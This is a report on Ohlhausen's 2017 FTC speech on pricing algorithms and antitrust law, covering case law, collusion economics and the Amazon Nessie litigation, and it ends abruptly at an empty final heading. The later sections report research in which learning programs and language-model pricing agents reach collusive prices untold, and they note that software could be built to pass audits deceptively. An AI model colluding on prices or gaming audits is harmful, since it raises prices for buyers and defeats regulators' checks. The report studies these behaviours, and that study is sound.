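# Maureen Ohlhausen's 2017 speech on pricing algorithms and antitrust law

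## The speech, its occasion and the law it relied on

*Should We Fear The Things That Go Beep In the Night?* (2017) is a speech about antitrust law and pricing algorithms by Maureen Ohlhausen, then Acting Chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce competition law. A pricing algorithm is a set of rules, run by a computer, that sets or recommends a price. By 2017 some academics and journalists worried that such software would let rival sellers keep prices high without meeting to fix them. Ohlhausen replied that antitrust law could already deal with several of these worries. Lawyers still quote the speech, mainly for the "Bob test" near its end. The test is to replace the word "algorithm" with "a guy named Bob" and ask whether Bob may lawfully do the same thing.

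### The speaker and the room

Ohlhausen worked on the FTC's staff for 11 years, the last four as director of its Office of Policy Planning, then went into private practice and returned as a commissioner in 2012, according to the FTC's account of her career. She led the agency from 25 January 2017 to 1 May 2018 (FTC, 2018). Commentators expected restraint from her. The National Law Review (2017) described her as a consistent critic of regulation who preached "regulatory humility" and wanted proof of tangible harm before the agency acted on privacy and data security. It also noted that three of the commission's five seats would soon be vacant, leaving only Ohlhausen, a Republican, and Terrell McSweeny, a Democrat.

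Ohlhausen gave the speech in New York on the evening of 23 May 2017, at a seminar on antitrust in the financial sector. The law firm Morgan Lewis organized it with Concurrences, an antitrust law review. The program (Morgan Lewis 2017) scheduled 25 minutes for her opening remarks, followed by a panel on litigation over financial products and another on payment systems, with speakers from companies including JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley and Bank of America. Neither panel was about pricing software. Ohlhausen began with an example familiar to a financial audience, saying that an order to buy 100 shares if the price falls to $50 is already an algorithm. She said such tools had spread from trading to the online pricing of consumer goods, and that alarm about them had spread to that use as well.

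Ohlhausen stated in a footnote on the first page that the views were her own and not necessarily those of the FTC or any other commissioner. The speech was therefore not agency policy or legal guidance, and she described it in the subtitle as only "some initial thoughts".

### The thesis and the book behind it

Ohlhausen qualified her thesis, telling the audience that "some of the concerns about algorithms are a bit alarmist" and that the existing legal framework could "already accommodate several of the current concerns". Elsewhere she said without qualification that the spread of algorithms raised "familiar issues that are well within the existing canon". Her examples support the narrower claim, since they cover only three uses of algorithms.

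She also distinguished the law from the means of enforcing it, conceding that agencies might have to change how they investigate, as they had when businesses moved from paper to email and text messages. She closed by saying that she was "not yet afraid" and that enforcers should stay vigilant. Four months later, in *Antitrust Enforcement in the Digital Age* (2017), she took a similar view of digital markets in general.

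The only work she cited for the alarm was *Virtual Competition* (Ezrachi and Stucke, 2016), by the law professors Ariel Ezrachi of Oxford and Maurice Stucke of Tennessee, who had been an antitrust prosecutor. *Virtual Competition* argued that online markets can look fiercely competitive while the firms that control the data and the algorithms weaken competition. Ezrachi told ProMarket (2016) that a "digitized hand", which corporations control and can manipulate, had pushed aside the invisible hand of the market. The book also criticized the use of personal data to find the price and sales pitch that will persuade each buyer, and the power of large platforms over the apps that depend on them, but Ohlhausen took up only the part about collusion.

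That part has four scenarios. In the first, people who have agreed to fix prices use algorithms to carry out the agreement. In the second, many competitors take their prices from a single algorithm. In the third, each firm independently programs its software to follow rivals' price rises and punish their discounts. In the fourth, learning algorithms arrive at high prices although nobody designed them to or told them to collude, and they are not carrying out a human agreement. This report calls the fourth scenario autonomous algorithmic collusion.

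David Price, who reviewed the book for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond's magazine, called its argument interesting speculation. Price (2016) pointed out in *The Web Taketh Away* that the largest online firms did not behave like companies with great market power, and that Amazon had a lower net profit margin than Walmart. This is a fair objection to the book's broader claims, but it has little bearing on the collusion scenarios, because a marketplace owner's profit margin does not show whether the sellers on it are matching one another's prices.

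### What counts as an agreement

Most of the dispute concerns Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890), which Ohlhausen applied without naming. It forbids agreements between separate firms that unreasonably restrain trade. The Sherman Act and the Clayton Act, which covers mergers among other things, remain the main US statutes in this area, as The Regulatory Review's *Antitrust and Algorithmic Pricing* (2025) notes. The Justice Department enforces antitrust law through civil suits and criminal prosecutions, while the FTC specializes in civil cases. The FTC relies on Section 5 of its founding act, which bans "unfair methods of competition". The Congressional Research Service's *Antitrust Law* explains that the Supreme Court reads those words to cover anything that violates the Sherman Act, as well as some practices that violate only its "spirit". That extra reach, which Ohlhausen did not discuss,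 might matter for conduct that involves no agreement.

The fullest official statement of the law from that week is the US contribution to *Algorithms and Collusion* (2017), a discussion among competition authorities at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The Justice Department and the FTC wrote it and dated it 26 May, three days after the speech. They explained that a firm that sets its own prices does not violate Section 1, even if it takes rivals' prices into account. A violation requires evidence of an agreement with another firm. The agencies justified this rule on policy grounds as well as by the text of the law. If courts could condemn a price for being too high, they would have to work out the right one, and the Supreme Court has said that judges make poor central planners.

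According to the agencies, a common understanding among competitors may count as an agreement even if they never state it expressly, and competitors who agree to follow a pricing formula may be fixing prices even if they name no specific price. Ohlhausen, however, described the "glue" that holds a cartel together as "an express agreement among competitors", so a listener could have thought the requirement was stricter than the one courts apply.

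Once a plaintiff or prosecutor has shown an agreement, courts judge it under one of two rules. Under the per se rule, some agreements, such as price fixing among competitors, are illegal without proof of their effects. Under the rule of reason, the court examines whether the agreement harms competition in a particular market. Ohlhausen was referring to the per se rule when she said that agreements among competitors to set prices are always unlawful. She also listed exchanges of sensitive, non-public information among the things enforcers prohibit. But courts generally judge an exchange of information by itself under the rule of reason, so the plaintiff has much more to prove.

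Section 1 does not cover independent parallel pricing, in which rivals charge similar prices because each watches the others and decides alone. Lawyers call this conscious parallelism, and economists often call the high prices that result tacit collusion. Buyers may pay as much as they would to a cartel, but the Supreme Court described the practice as "not in itself unlawful" in the 1993 *Brooke Group* case. Ohlhausen defended that rule with the example of an imaginary town with three gas stations.

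A hub-and-spoke conspiracy falls between the cartel and the lone firm. It is an unlawful agreement among competitors (the spokes) arranged through a common intermediary (the hub). Separate deals between the hub and each spoke are not enough. The spokes must also share a common understanding, called the rim, that joins those deals into one agreement. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), a dominant cinema chain sent all the film distributors the same letter, asking for minimum ticket prices and an end to evening double features, and each distributor could see that its rivals had received the same proposal. In *Toys "R" Us* (2000), a retailer orchestrated an agreement among competing toy suppliers. In the US note to the OECD, the agencies wrote that a hub can supply the rim by assuring each spoke that it need comply only if all the others do.

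They then applied the idea to software. If competing firms each sign up to use one platform's pricing algorithm, evidence of a common understanding that all of them will use it could prove an unlawful agreement, even if the firms never spoke to each other. If they instead buy the same software without knowing that their rivals have it, they have not broken Section 1, even if their prices line up just as closely. Many cases fall between these two. Ezrachi and Stucke, in *Sustainable and Unchallenged Algorithmic Tacit Collusion*, asked about firms that deliberately but separately choose the same algorithm, knowing that it will make parallel pricing easier. They called the liability of such firms "an interesting issue" and did not resolve it.

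### The order of the argument

Ohlhausen started with what she called the easiest question, a single firm that uses an algorithm to watch the market and change its prices almost instantly. She said this is lawful as long as the firm acts alone. She then discussed collusion in which executives use their software to send each other signals that outsiders will miss, which she considered ordinary price fixing through a new channel. In her last case, the algorithm acts as a hub. Competitors hand their pricing to one outside vendor, which learns each firm's confidential strategy and can then set prices to suit the whole industry. She compared the algorithm to a hypothetical person named Bob and concluded that an algorithm "probably" may not do anything that Bob may not do.

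Ohlhausen's hub-and-spoke example leaves out the rim, a common understanding among the competing firms. She did not say whether the firms knew that their rivals had hired the same vendor, or whether they expected the vendor to coordinate them. Three days later, the agencies described such an understanding as what makes the arrangement one agreement among competitors.

Her way of dividing the subject is still in use. *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (Sethi, 2026) sets out the principles of agreement, then covers single-firm use and hub-and-spoke arrangements under separate headings. It also has headings for intent and for the difference between public and nonpublic data.

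Three of the four scenarios in *Virtual Competition* have a counterpart in the speech; the exception is autonomous algorithmic collusion. Ohlhausen observed that certain algorithms become more accurate as they find patterns in data, but she did not consider what happens if they find that high prices are profitable.

Ohlhausen and Ezrachi and Stucke hardly disagreed on the clearest cases. In *Algorithmic Collusion*, a paper submitted to the same OECD meeting, Ezrachi and Stucke (2017) call the legal position "unremarkable" when people agree to collude and technology helps them do it. They did not expect trouble in most markets. They feared tacit collusion in concentrated markets with similar products and visible prices, where they thought software that responds to every discount at once could spread the problem from markets with two sellers to markets with perhaps five or six. "Alarmist" is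 a strong word for a prediction with so many conditions, and showing that the law covers cartels run by software does not address the concern about tacit collusion.

### Two other official texts of the same week

McSweeny had spoken on the same subject in Oxford the day before. In *Algorithms and Coordinated Effects* (McSweeny, 2017), she raised concerns that pricing algorithms may make outright collusion more effective, help rivals coordinate without any agreement, and let sellers charge certain groups of customers more. She accepted that the law already covers outright collusion, but thought software might make it more frequent and harder to detect.

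Ohlhausen called the worry about coordination without agreement "largely theoretical" but not fanciful. As theoretical evidence, she cited a model by the economist Bruno Salcedo in which firms can eventually decode each other's algorithms. Prices in the model approach the monopoly level, and firms that can hide their algorithms choose not to. These results depend on the assumption that decoding is possible.

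Her practical evidence came from a *Wall Street Journal* article published two weeks earlier. The Danish fuel retailer OK had hired a pricing-software company in 2011 because of a decade-old price war, and in a pilot study the stations that ran the software averaged 5% higher margins. McSweeny cautioned that a retailer does not break the law by deciding to use such software, and that no one could tell without more information whether the extra margin came from softer competition between stations or from charging more to drivers who do not shop around. The head of one pricing-software firm had given the second explanation, describing his product as "making margin on people who don't care". The pilot is therefore evidence that the software paid for itself, but it does not yet show tacit collusion.

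McSweeny said that if research found that pricing algorithms make coordination easier under certain conditions, enforcers might need to be more aggressive about "coordinated effects", the part of merger review concerned with whether a deal would help the remaining firms move their prices together. She did not want to outlaw the algorithms. Ohlhausen also relied on merger review to contain parallel pricing, and she accepted that agencies assessing later mergers should take into account tools that make rivals easier to watch. The two commissioners differed mostly in how worried they were, and McSweeny wanted research to settle how much worry was justified.

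The US note to the OECD, written on behalf of both agencies, took much the same position as Ohlhausen. The agencies conceded a good part of the mechanism that troubled Ezrachi and Stucke: where fast automated pricing is widespread, a firm probably gains less by offering a discount, because rivals can detect and match it so quickly. They still saw no reason to change the line between legal and illegal conduct. They said agencies should keep prosecuting collusion directly and policing the risk of parallel pricing through merger control. But they did not examine what pricing algorithms imply for merger analysis, which a footnote placed outside the paper's scope.

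Wolters Kluwer's *OECD Workshop Addresses Algorithms and Collusion Issues*, an account of the June meeting, reports that the participating authorities seemed unconvinced that dramatic reform was needed, though all of them wanted further study. In the first footnote of their note, the US agencies assumed that humans write the pricing program. They set aside the possibility that machines might make decisions their programming did not dictate or allow for, calling it "too speculative to consider at this time". Four days earlier, McSweeny had asked researchers to find out whether increasingly autonomous software tends to reach a collusive outcome without being programmed to.

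## Why rivals may watch and match each other's prices

### Three gas stations in the desert

Ohlhausen set her example in 1970, in a small desert town with three gas stations around its only stoplight. Nobody else sells gas within 150 miles, and the three stations have charged essentially the same price for years. At 6:00 every Monday morning, one owner raises the price on his sign by five cents a gallon, and at 10:00 he lowers it by the same amount. He never discusses prices with the other two owners.

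According to Ohlhausen, a gas station owner who raises his price by five cents has done nothing unlawful, and either of his two rivals may decide to copy him. Even if all three stations end up charging five cents more and stay there, they have not broken antitrust law. He and a competitor would break it if they agreed on the increase.

She would leave the stations alone because she saw "no sensible remedy". A court would have to tell each owner to ignore the other signs, and she thought such orders would inevitably lead to price regulation. Besides *Brooke Group*, she cited *Reserve Supply* (1992), in which a federal appeals court called such pricing undesirable but asked how anyone could order a firm to set prices without regard to its competitors' likely reactions. Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, had asked the same question in a 1988 opinion, quoted at length in *Developing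 Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Harrington, 2019). The argument rests on what courts can do. Even on this view, buyers are worse off, so the argument would lose most of its force if someone devised a workable order.

Ohlhausen also thought the problem was rare. The three stations in her example sell an identical product in many small transactions, so the owner who raises prices first risks little. Everyone can also see every price. If any one of these conditions is missing, she said, the arrangement will generally fail. For example, a station that could discount secretly would have a strong incentive to do so.

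Merger control, Ohlhausen's indirect remedy, can prevent a fourth station from being bought by one of the three, but it can't help a town that never had more than three. It also does nothing when new technology makes prices easier to watch and no merger has taken place.

### Binoculars and the speed of a reply

Ohlhausen then supposed that the owners cannot easily see each other's signs, so they buy binoculars. She granted that binoculars make tacit coordination easier, but said nobody would ban them, because firms are entitled to understand their markets. She applied the same reasoning to a single firm's pricing algorithm.

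An owner with binoculars can see a rival's price, but he still has to fetch a ladder to change his own sign. Pricing software can both check the rival's price and change the owner's. This speed matters because the faster rivals match a price cut, the less a station gains by making it. In an invented example, which is not in the speech, three stations each sell 1,000 gallons a day at a margin of 10 cents a gallon and earn $100. If one cuts its price by a cent and takes all the customers, it sells 3,000 gallons at a 9-cent margin and earns $270, a gain of $170 a day. Once the others match the cut, it sells 1,000 gallons at that margin and earns $90, which is $10 a day less than before the cut.

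The cut earns $170 if the rivals take a day to respond, and the later losses take 17 days to cancel that gain. If they respond within a minute, the gain is only about 12 cents and is gone in 17 minutes, so no owner would have much reason to cut the price.

Faster responses also make it cheaper to be the first to raise prices. A station that raises its price by a cent loses all its sales, worth $100 a day, until the others follow, and then earns $10 a day more than before. If the others take a day to follow, the station needs ten days to recover what it lost, but if they take a minute, it loses only 7 cents. The rivals have a reason to wait, since they share the leader's customers in the meantime, but they gain very little if the leader's software can drop the price again a minute later.

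The example is exaggerated, because real drivers do not all cross the road for one cent. But Ezrachi and Stucke worried about the same mechanism, fearing that instant responses to price cuts would make discounting pointless. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (Cho and Williams, 2024) quotes Stucke repeating the point in 2023, when he wrote that algorithms monitor and respond to rivals' online prices, "thereby inhibiting rivals from gaining sales through discounts".

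This weakens Ohlhausen's reassurance that parallel pricing tends to break down by itself, because the breakdown depends on a station profiting from a discount before the others notice. Discounts that software cannot detect, such as a private deal with a trucking company, would still work as she described. The evidence also doesn't refute her legal argument, since each station still decides alone.

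### Programs that learn to keep prices high

In the example above, somebody wrote the rule that matches rivals' prices. The main gap in the speech is autonomous algorithmic collusion, in which nobody wrote such a rule. Ohlhausen, Owings and Allen, writing as lawyers in private practice, called it "an area to watch" in *What About Bob?* (2024) and cited a 2023 OECD paper that had found no conclusive evidence of a significant problem.

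Harrington defines collusion as a strategy that keeps prices high by rewarding a rival for charging a high price and punishing it for departing from one. He illustrates this with two firms that can each charge a high or a low price. If both charge the low price, each earns 2 per period. If both charge the high price, each earns 4. If one undercuts the other, it earns 6 and its rival earns 1. In a single period, a firm earns more by charging the low price, whatever its rival does. But suppose the firms compete repeatedly, and both charge the high price until one undercuts, then the low price in every later period. The undercutter earns 6 once and 2 per period after that, instead of a steady 4. Its total earnings are higher after one period, equal after two and lower from the third onward. A firm that cares enough about future earnings will therefore keep charging the high price.

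A person can write such a strategy into a program, but Calvano and colleagues (2020) tested whether programs would find one by themselves. They used Q-learning, a simple method in which a program keeps a table estimating the long-run profit from each price in each situation. The program usually picks the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tries another, and corrects the table according to the result. Two such programs repeatedly set prices at the same time, each instructed only to maximize its own profit. They settled on high prices, and when one undercut the other, the other punished it with low prices for a while before prices climbed back. In the baseline case, the sellers captured about 85% of the difference between competitive and monopoly profits. With four sellers, the figure was 56%.

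The programs learned very slowly. Harrington's two-price example needs a table of eight entries, while the one in Calvano's experiment had 3,375. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) estimates that visiting each entry 20 times, on average, takes 67,500 rounds of trying prices at random. That is 185 years for a seller that changes its price once a day, or 47 days for one that changes it every minute. The programs cannot learn to collude during those rounds, because a rival that prices at random does not punish price cuts. A firm could train its program in a simulated market beforehand, but it would then rely on the simulated rival behaving like the real one.

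The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German gas stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad and colleagues (2020) inferred which stations had adopted it from abrupt changes in how each station priced. Margins rose by about 9% at adopting stations with competitors nearby, but not at those without any. In places with two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted the software, but rose by 28% when both did.

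This partly answers McSweeny's question about whether the extra margin in the Danish pilot came from softer competition or from drivers who do not shop around. If the software were only finding inattentive drivers, stations without competitors should have gained too. The rise was also gradual. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* notes that it took a couple of years, about as long as human sellers took to reach collusive prices in an earlier study. That is consistent with the programs learning, but the German data contain prices and not code, so they cannot show whether the software discovered a collusive strategy or followed a matching rule that a programmer had written.

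### Language models, and the doubts about real markets

Since then, researchers have used large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, to set prices. Fish and colleagues found that these pricing agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, and that harmless-looking changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high prices went. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) builds on that work and treats language models as plausible candidates for setting prices in real markets. The objection about slow learning does not apply to these models because they don't need a long period of random trials.

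Another objection is that Calvano's two programs were of the same kind, while real competitors may well use different ones. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), a DeepSeek language model faced a Q-learning program in ten runs of up to 1,000 periods each, and sustained collusion did not emerge. In one version the experimenters froze the Q-learner's strategy, and the language model wrote that it wanted to foster stability, but stable high prices did not follow. However, *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025), which studies the choices of the people who design the programs, concludes that differences in sellers' pricing technology can increase collusion.

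Other economists doubt the original simulations. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, summarize several critiques. Den Boer and colleagues re-examined Calvano's method and concluded that the simulations "do not give sufficient evidence" that such programs systematically learn collusive strategies. Abada and Lambin found that apparent collusion can occur because programs stop experimenting too early. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) objects that in most simulations the sellers move simultaneously or take strict turns, which it calls "unrealistic in most markets", and that each seller knows the other's current price exactly. The objection about price information is similar to Ohlhausen's point that parallel pricing needs complete transparency.

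In *Algorithmic collusion*, Dorner (2021) thought it too early to change the law for self-learning programs, partly because machine learning could not yet handle a complicated market. Language models have made that reason much weaker. His objection that the simulated markets are too simple still applies to much of the research. The evidence so far shows that similar programs can collude on their own in small, transparent markets, but not how common such collusion is.

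High prices can also arise without punishment. Cho and Williams built a model of two sellers that maximize only current profit, and so have no reason to punish each other. Each seller's program estimates how far the rival's price moves with its own. Sometimes random disturbances push both prices the same way. Each program then estimates that the rival follows its increases, so it raises its price, which reinforces the other's estimate. Prices climb nearly to the monopoly level, then fall back as the correlation fades. These episodes die out as the number of sellers grows. A court that saw only the prices might mistake the fall for a price war between cartel members.

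Jo, Creel and colleagues (2025), in *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing*, describe another way algorithms can weaken competition. In their model, two firms use software to guess which customers need a discount. If each program wrongly refuses one in five of those customers and the mistakes are independent, only one in 25 is refused by both firms, compared with one in five if the programs are identical. Buyers in the model are always worse off as the programs' errors become more alike, yet a firm will sometimes choose a less accurate program because it agrees with the rival's. Jo and colleagues suggest that courts might treat such a choice as circumstantial evidence of an agreement, since it makes little sense for a firm acting alone.

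### Could a court forbid the program?

Harrington, who cites Ohlhausen's speech as a sign of official interest, agrees that Section 1 does not cover autonomous algorithmic collusion. The managers have not communicated and did not foresee that their programs would collude, so they have no common understanding. He does not think a court would find a common understanding between the programs either.

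But Harrington argues that the law can still change. He says courts tolerate collusion without communication because they cannot see the strategy in a manager's head, and so cannot tell it from an innocent reaction to costs or demand. When a program sets the price, the strategy is in the code, which an investigator can read. The investigator can also feed the program invented market data and see how it responds. Harrington proposes that the law ban certain kinds of pricing algorithm. A judge could then order a firm to stop using a program without setting a price, which answers Ohlhausen's claim that any remedy would end in price regulation.

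Sethi goes further and argues that courts could do this under Section 1 as it stands. On this view, adopting a collusive algorithm is the extra element that separates a tacit agreement from lawful parallel pricing. Experts would check hand-written rules for instructions that collusively tie a firm's price to its rivals' prices, and would run learning programs in a simulated market to see whether they settle on reward and punishment. Sethi claims that such a ban would have no "error costs", because firms can have the benefits of pricing software without the collusive features.

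That claim is too strong, since Harrington himself expects mistakes. He proposes to judge a ban by the probability that it catches a collusive program divided by the probability that it catches a competitive one. A ban that caught 80% of collusive programs and 4% of competitive ones would have a ratio of 20. If the features that support collusion also make software efficient, the ratio will be low however the ban is worded, and the law will either have no effect or discourage competition.

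A ban on punishment would be hard to draft. In the gas station example above, an instruction to match any rival's discount within a minute makes discounting pointless, but a station might also adopt it simply to keep its customers. Dorner distinguishes punishment that costs the punisher money, which is good evidence of a collusive plan, from a price cut that is just a selfish response to being undercut. Instant matching is usually a selfish response. A ban would also miss the sellers in Cho and Williams's model, who do not punish at all. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) cites similar results for Q-learning programs that are too simple to learn a punishment.

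Hartline and colleagues also object that inspecting code is expensive and may expose trade secrets, and that a neural network's code is little help in predicting what it will do. They add that testers cannot try every market condition, and that a firm might build a program that behaves well only during tests, as Volkswagen did with its diesel engines.

They propose a statistical audit of the data a program records while in use. The auditor calculates how much more the seller would have earned if, every time it charged a given price, it had charged some other price instead. In their example, two sellers with costs of 0.10 and 0.20 would compete at prices of about 0.50 and 0.55, and could collude at 0.60 and 0.66. A seller that kept charging the collusive price would have repeatedly missed chances to earn more by cutting its price, so it would fail the audit unless its costs could plausibly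 have been higher.

The audit holds rivals' prices fixed in this calculation, so it judges a seller without regard to its competitors' likely reactions, which is what Breyer thought no court could sensibly order. There is still reason to doubt that a court should order it, since a station that declines to start a price war it cannot win is behaving normally. Hartline and colleagues also admit that a seller could pass by acting as though its costs were higher than they are. Ohlhausen's "no sensible remedy" was therefore too sweeping for prices set by software, but nobody has yet shown in a real market that one of these remedies can distinguish collusion from competition.

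### Project Nessie

The FTC is already challenging one firm's algorithm without alleging any agreement. In September 2023 it sued Amazon, partly over a tool code-named Project Nessie. The FTC alleges that Nessie identified products on which other online stores were likely to match an Amazon price increase, and that Amazon then raised those prices and took more than $1 billion from American households. The journalist David Shepardson reported Amazon's reply that the FTC "grossly mischaracterizes" the tool. Amazon said it had used Nessie to try to stop its price matching from producing unusual results, and had abandoned it several years earlier.

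If the allegation is right, Amazon did the same thing as the owner with the ladder, but with a forecast of which rivals would follow. The FTC therefore brought the claim under its own statute, as an unfair method of competition, rather than under Section 1.

Ohlhausen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the premise of the Bob test "may reach its limit" here. Bob has always been free to react to public prices, they argued, and even to punish a rival with steep discounts, provided they are not predatory. But Bob could not watch and respond as frequently as the FTC describes, and the FTC says this frequency is what reduces competition. They also argued, on the other side, that antitrust law has never blocked technology that improves on human work, and that comparing prices is the essence of competition. They left the question open, which is a real concession because, under the binoculars argument,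 a faster or sharper tool made no legal difference.

Judge John Chun of the federal court in Seattle refused to dismiss the Nessie claim on 30 September 2024. According to Sethi, the judge treated Nessie as the conduct of a single firm, which the FTC Act covers only if the FTC also shows anticompetitive intent. That requirement would make the ruling of little use against autonomous algorithmic collusion, which can occur without anyone intending it.

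No court has yet decided whether Nessie was unlawful. The trial had been set for October 2026 (AM 920 The Answer, *Judge rules the FTC can proceed with antitrust lawsuit against Amazon*), but Chun is now due to hear the case without a jury from 29 March 2027 (Rhodes, 2026, *Price Fixing*). Much of the case concerns other conduct, including rules that allegedly stop sellers from offering lower prices elsewhere. In October 2026 Amazon and the FTC were still arguing over whether to keep the March start, because a California judge had called the January date for a related trial unrealistic (Law360, *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*). Both sides answered each other's pretrial motions on 25 November, and their replies are due on 23 December.

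## Algorithms as tools of a human agreement, and the test of a guy named Bob

The Nessie case concerns one firm acting alone, while Ohlhausen's other two cases involve several competitors. In the first, executives agree on prices through software signals that only their rivals can read. She admitted that this might sound "pretty exotic and scary" but said it was familiar. She cited as precedent a case the Justice Department had brought against the airlines in the early 1990s.

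### Fares that nobody could buy yet

The Airline Tariff Publishing Company, which the airlines owned, collected fare changes from nearly every US carrier at least once each working day. It sent them to the carriers and to travel agents' booking systems. An airline could attach a "first ticket date" to a fare, the day it was due to go on sale. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company, et al.* (1994), which gives the government's side, describes how the airlines used these dates to bargain over fares. One airline would file a higher fare with a future date. Rivals filed the same fare and date if they liked the increase, or a counterproposal if they wanted something else. The airlines kept postponing the date until every significant competitor had agreed to the increase, and then they all raised their fares together.

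The airlines also used fares to punish each other. In April 1989 American was discounting a few of its daily flights between Dallas and Chicago, and Delta offered the same discount on all of its flights on that route. American responded by filing low fares between Dallas and Atlanta, two of Delta's hubs, with the same footnote code and expiry date as its Chicago discounts. A Delta employee who noticed the match called the Atlanta fares "obvious retaliation". Delta cut its discount back to two flights, and American withdrew the Atlanta fares before they were due to expire. The price of a round trip between Dallas and Chicago rose by as much as $138.

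The department counted more than fifty such agreements. An economist estimated that one of them cost passengers at least $11 million in just 29 of the 400 markets it affected.

These facts fit Ohlhausen's description well. Travel agents could not see the footnote codes, while the airlines used programs to sort each day's filings and see what their rivals were planning. But people wrote and read the messages, and they left remarks like the Delta employee's that investigators could find. Programs that sent and read the signals by themselves would leave no such remarks, although their code and records might be used as evidence instead.

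The case is also hard to reconcile with her example of a gas station owner who raises his price for four hours every Monday and then lowers it again. He may well be sending a message too, yet she said he breaks no law. One difference is that he sells gas at the higher price and loses customers if nobody follows him. An airline that posted a future fare risked nothing, because no passenger could buy it yet. She did not say in the speech how much a seller must risk before a signal counts as ordinary pricing, and software can change a real price for a few seconds at almost no cost.

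### What the court decided

Ohlhausen said that the enforcers and the court had "little trouble understanding the legal implications" of what the airlines did. This is true of the enforcers. When the last airlines settled in 1994, Anne Bingman, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, compared their use of the system to conspiring by telephone or in hotel rooms. She said the method was new but it was price fixing "plain and simple", according to Deseret News' *Airlines to Settle Price Fixing Charges*. Ohlhausen's Bob test rests on much the same argument.

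The court's role was smaller than Ohlhausen suggested. In the opinion she cited, *United States v. Airline Tariff Pub. Co.* (1993), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia only approved a settlement with two of the eight airlines, United and USAir. The judge had to decide whether the settlement was in the public interest, and explained in a footnote that the government's chances of proving its case were irrelevant to that question. The overwhelming majority of the more than 700 comments the court received opposed the settlement. Travel agents and consumer groups feared that a ban on ticket dates would hide useful information from passengers. The judge thought both sides' positions had "surface merit", found it difficult to predict which would prove right, and deferred to the government.

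The other six airlines and the publishing company were still contesting the case at that point. They settled in March 1994 without a trial, findings or any admission, so no court ruled that the signals amounted to an agreement. The US note to the OECD acknowledged that the Justice Department had "settled accusations", but it too stated as fact that the system had enabled the airlines to fix prices.

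The terms of the settlement matter more to Ohlhausen's argument than the opinion does. They banned first ticket dates and any fare posted solely to tell rivals about planned changes, but left each airline free to consider public information about the others' fares. A judge can enforce such an order without setting fares. Ohlhausen had said that parallel pricing has no sensible remedy, but this settlement suggests that a court can at least remove some of the devices that make it easier, provided the firms agreed to create them. The order still needed policing, and the Department of Justice's *U.S. v. American Airlines* (2004) lists a contempt filing against American on 6 August 2004, four days before the ten-year judgment was due to expire.

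### The poster sellers

A case that Ohlhausen did not mention supports her argument better, because two of the three defendants had pleaded guilty by May 2017. The Department of Justice's *Former E-Commerce Executive Charged with Price Fixing* announced the antitrust division's first prosecution involving an online marketplace in April 2015. The executive, David Topkins, worked for a Californian seller of posters and framed art. According to the Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2015), he discussed prices with rival sellers between September 2013 and January 2014. They agreed to fix the prices of certain posters on Amazon's marketplace, and then agreed on the pricing algorithms they would use to do so.

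The Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2015) of another seller, Trod, and its director says the conspirators used commercially available software that collected competitors' prices and applied whatever rules the seller chose. According to the OECD note, one conspirator set its software to find the lowest price charged by any seller outside the group and go just below it. The other set its software to match the first conspirator's price.

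Suppose the cheapest seller outside the conspiracy charged $10 for a poster. The first conspirator would charge, say, $9.99, and the second would match it. Both would undercut that seller but not each other. If they had been competing, the second might have charged $9.98, then the first $9.97, and so on. The conspirators checked prices now and then, but the scheme mostly ran automatically.

The case was easy for prosecutors because the sellers had talked to each other. If the second seller had decided alone to match the first, the software could have followed the same two rules and produced the same prices, and nobody would have broken Section 1. Topkins's case therefore confirms that software is no defense to a proven agreement, but it doesn't show how to find an agreement when the prices are the only evidence.

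The plea agreement put the affected sales at only $575,000, and the department recommended a fine of $20,000, the minimum under the sentencing guidelines.

### Cartels that confess, and cartels that nobody finds

Ohlhausen considered the objection that software would make price fixing impossible to detect. She answered that secret cartels have always been hard to find, and that the Justice Department's leniency program does not depend on finding them because it rewards the conspirator who comes forward early and threatens the rest with heavy penalties. She added that the department had imposed about $11 billion in fines for criminal price fixing since 1997, and that the average prison sentence for executives in recent years was 22 months. To her, this suggested that the program was "already working pretty well" and would also work when cartels used algorithms.

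These figures cover only the cartels that the department caught. The fines could total $11 billion whether it caught nine cartels in ten or one in ten. A rising total could mean better detection, more cartels or larger ones. The figures also come from a budget request to Congress, in which an agency has every reason to present its work well. They are good evidence that getting caught is expensive, but judging how well the department detects cartels would require an estimate of how many escape, and Ohlhausen offered none.

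Her claim that leniency doesn't depend on outside detection is also only partly right, since the fear of getting caught is much of what makes a firm confess. Suppose a firm expects to earn another $10 million if its cartel continues, but faces a $50 million fine if caught and no fine if it confesses. If it thinks the chance of getting caught is 30%, the expected fine is $15 million, which is more than it would earn from the cartel, so it is better off confessing. If hidden signals cut that chance to 10%, the expected fine falls to $5 million and the firm is better off keeping quiet.

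Part of that chance is the risk that a partner will confess first, which better concealment doesn't directly reduce. But when the partners all feel safer from investigators, each is less likely to confess, so they also have less to fear from one another.

The poster case, in which the confession followed detection, fits this account. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Online retailers should tread carefully after Trod* suggests that the American investigation drove another poster seller, GB eye, to confess in Britain.

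Bill Baer, who headed the antitrust division when it prosecuted the poster sellers, was less confident than Ohlhausen. In *Written Testimony of Bill Baer*, given to a Senate subcommittee in December 2023, Baer (2023) warned that collusion through a shared vendor seemed to be increasing and that "detection is not easy". He also pointed out that cartels tend to last longer when members can quickly spot and punish a cheater, which pricing software does well. Leniency has a further limit that Ohlhausen did not discuss. It needs someone who knows about the agreement and can confess to it, and there is no such person when algorithms collude autonomously.

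### A guy named Bob

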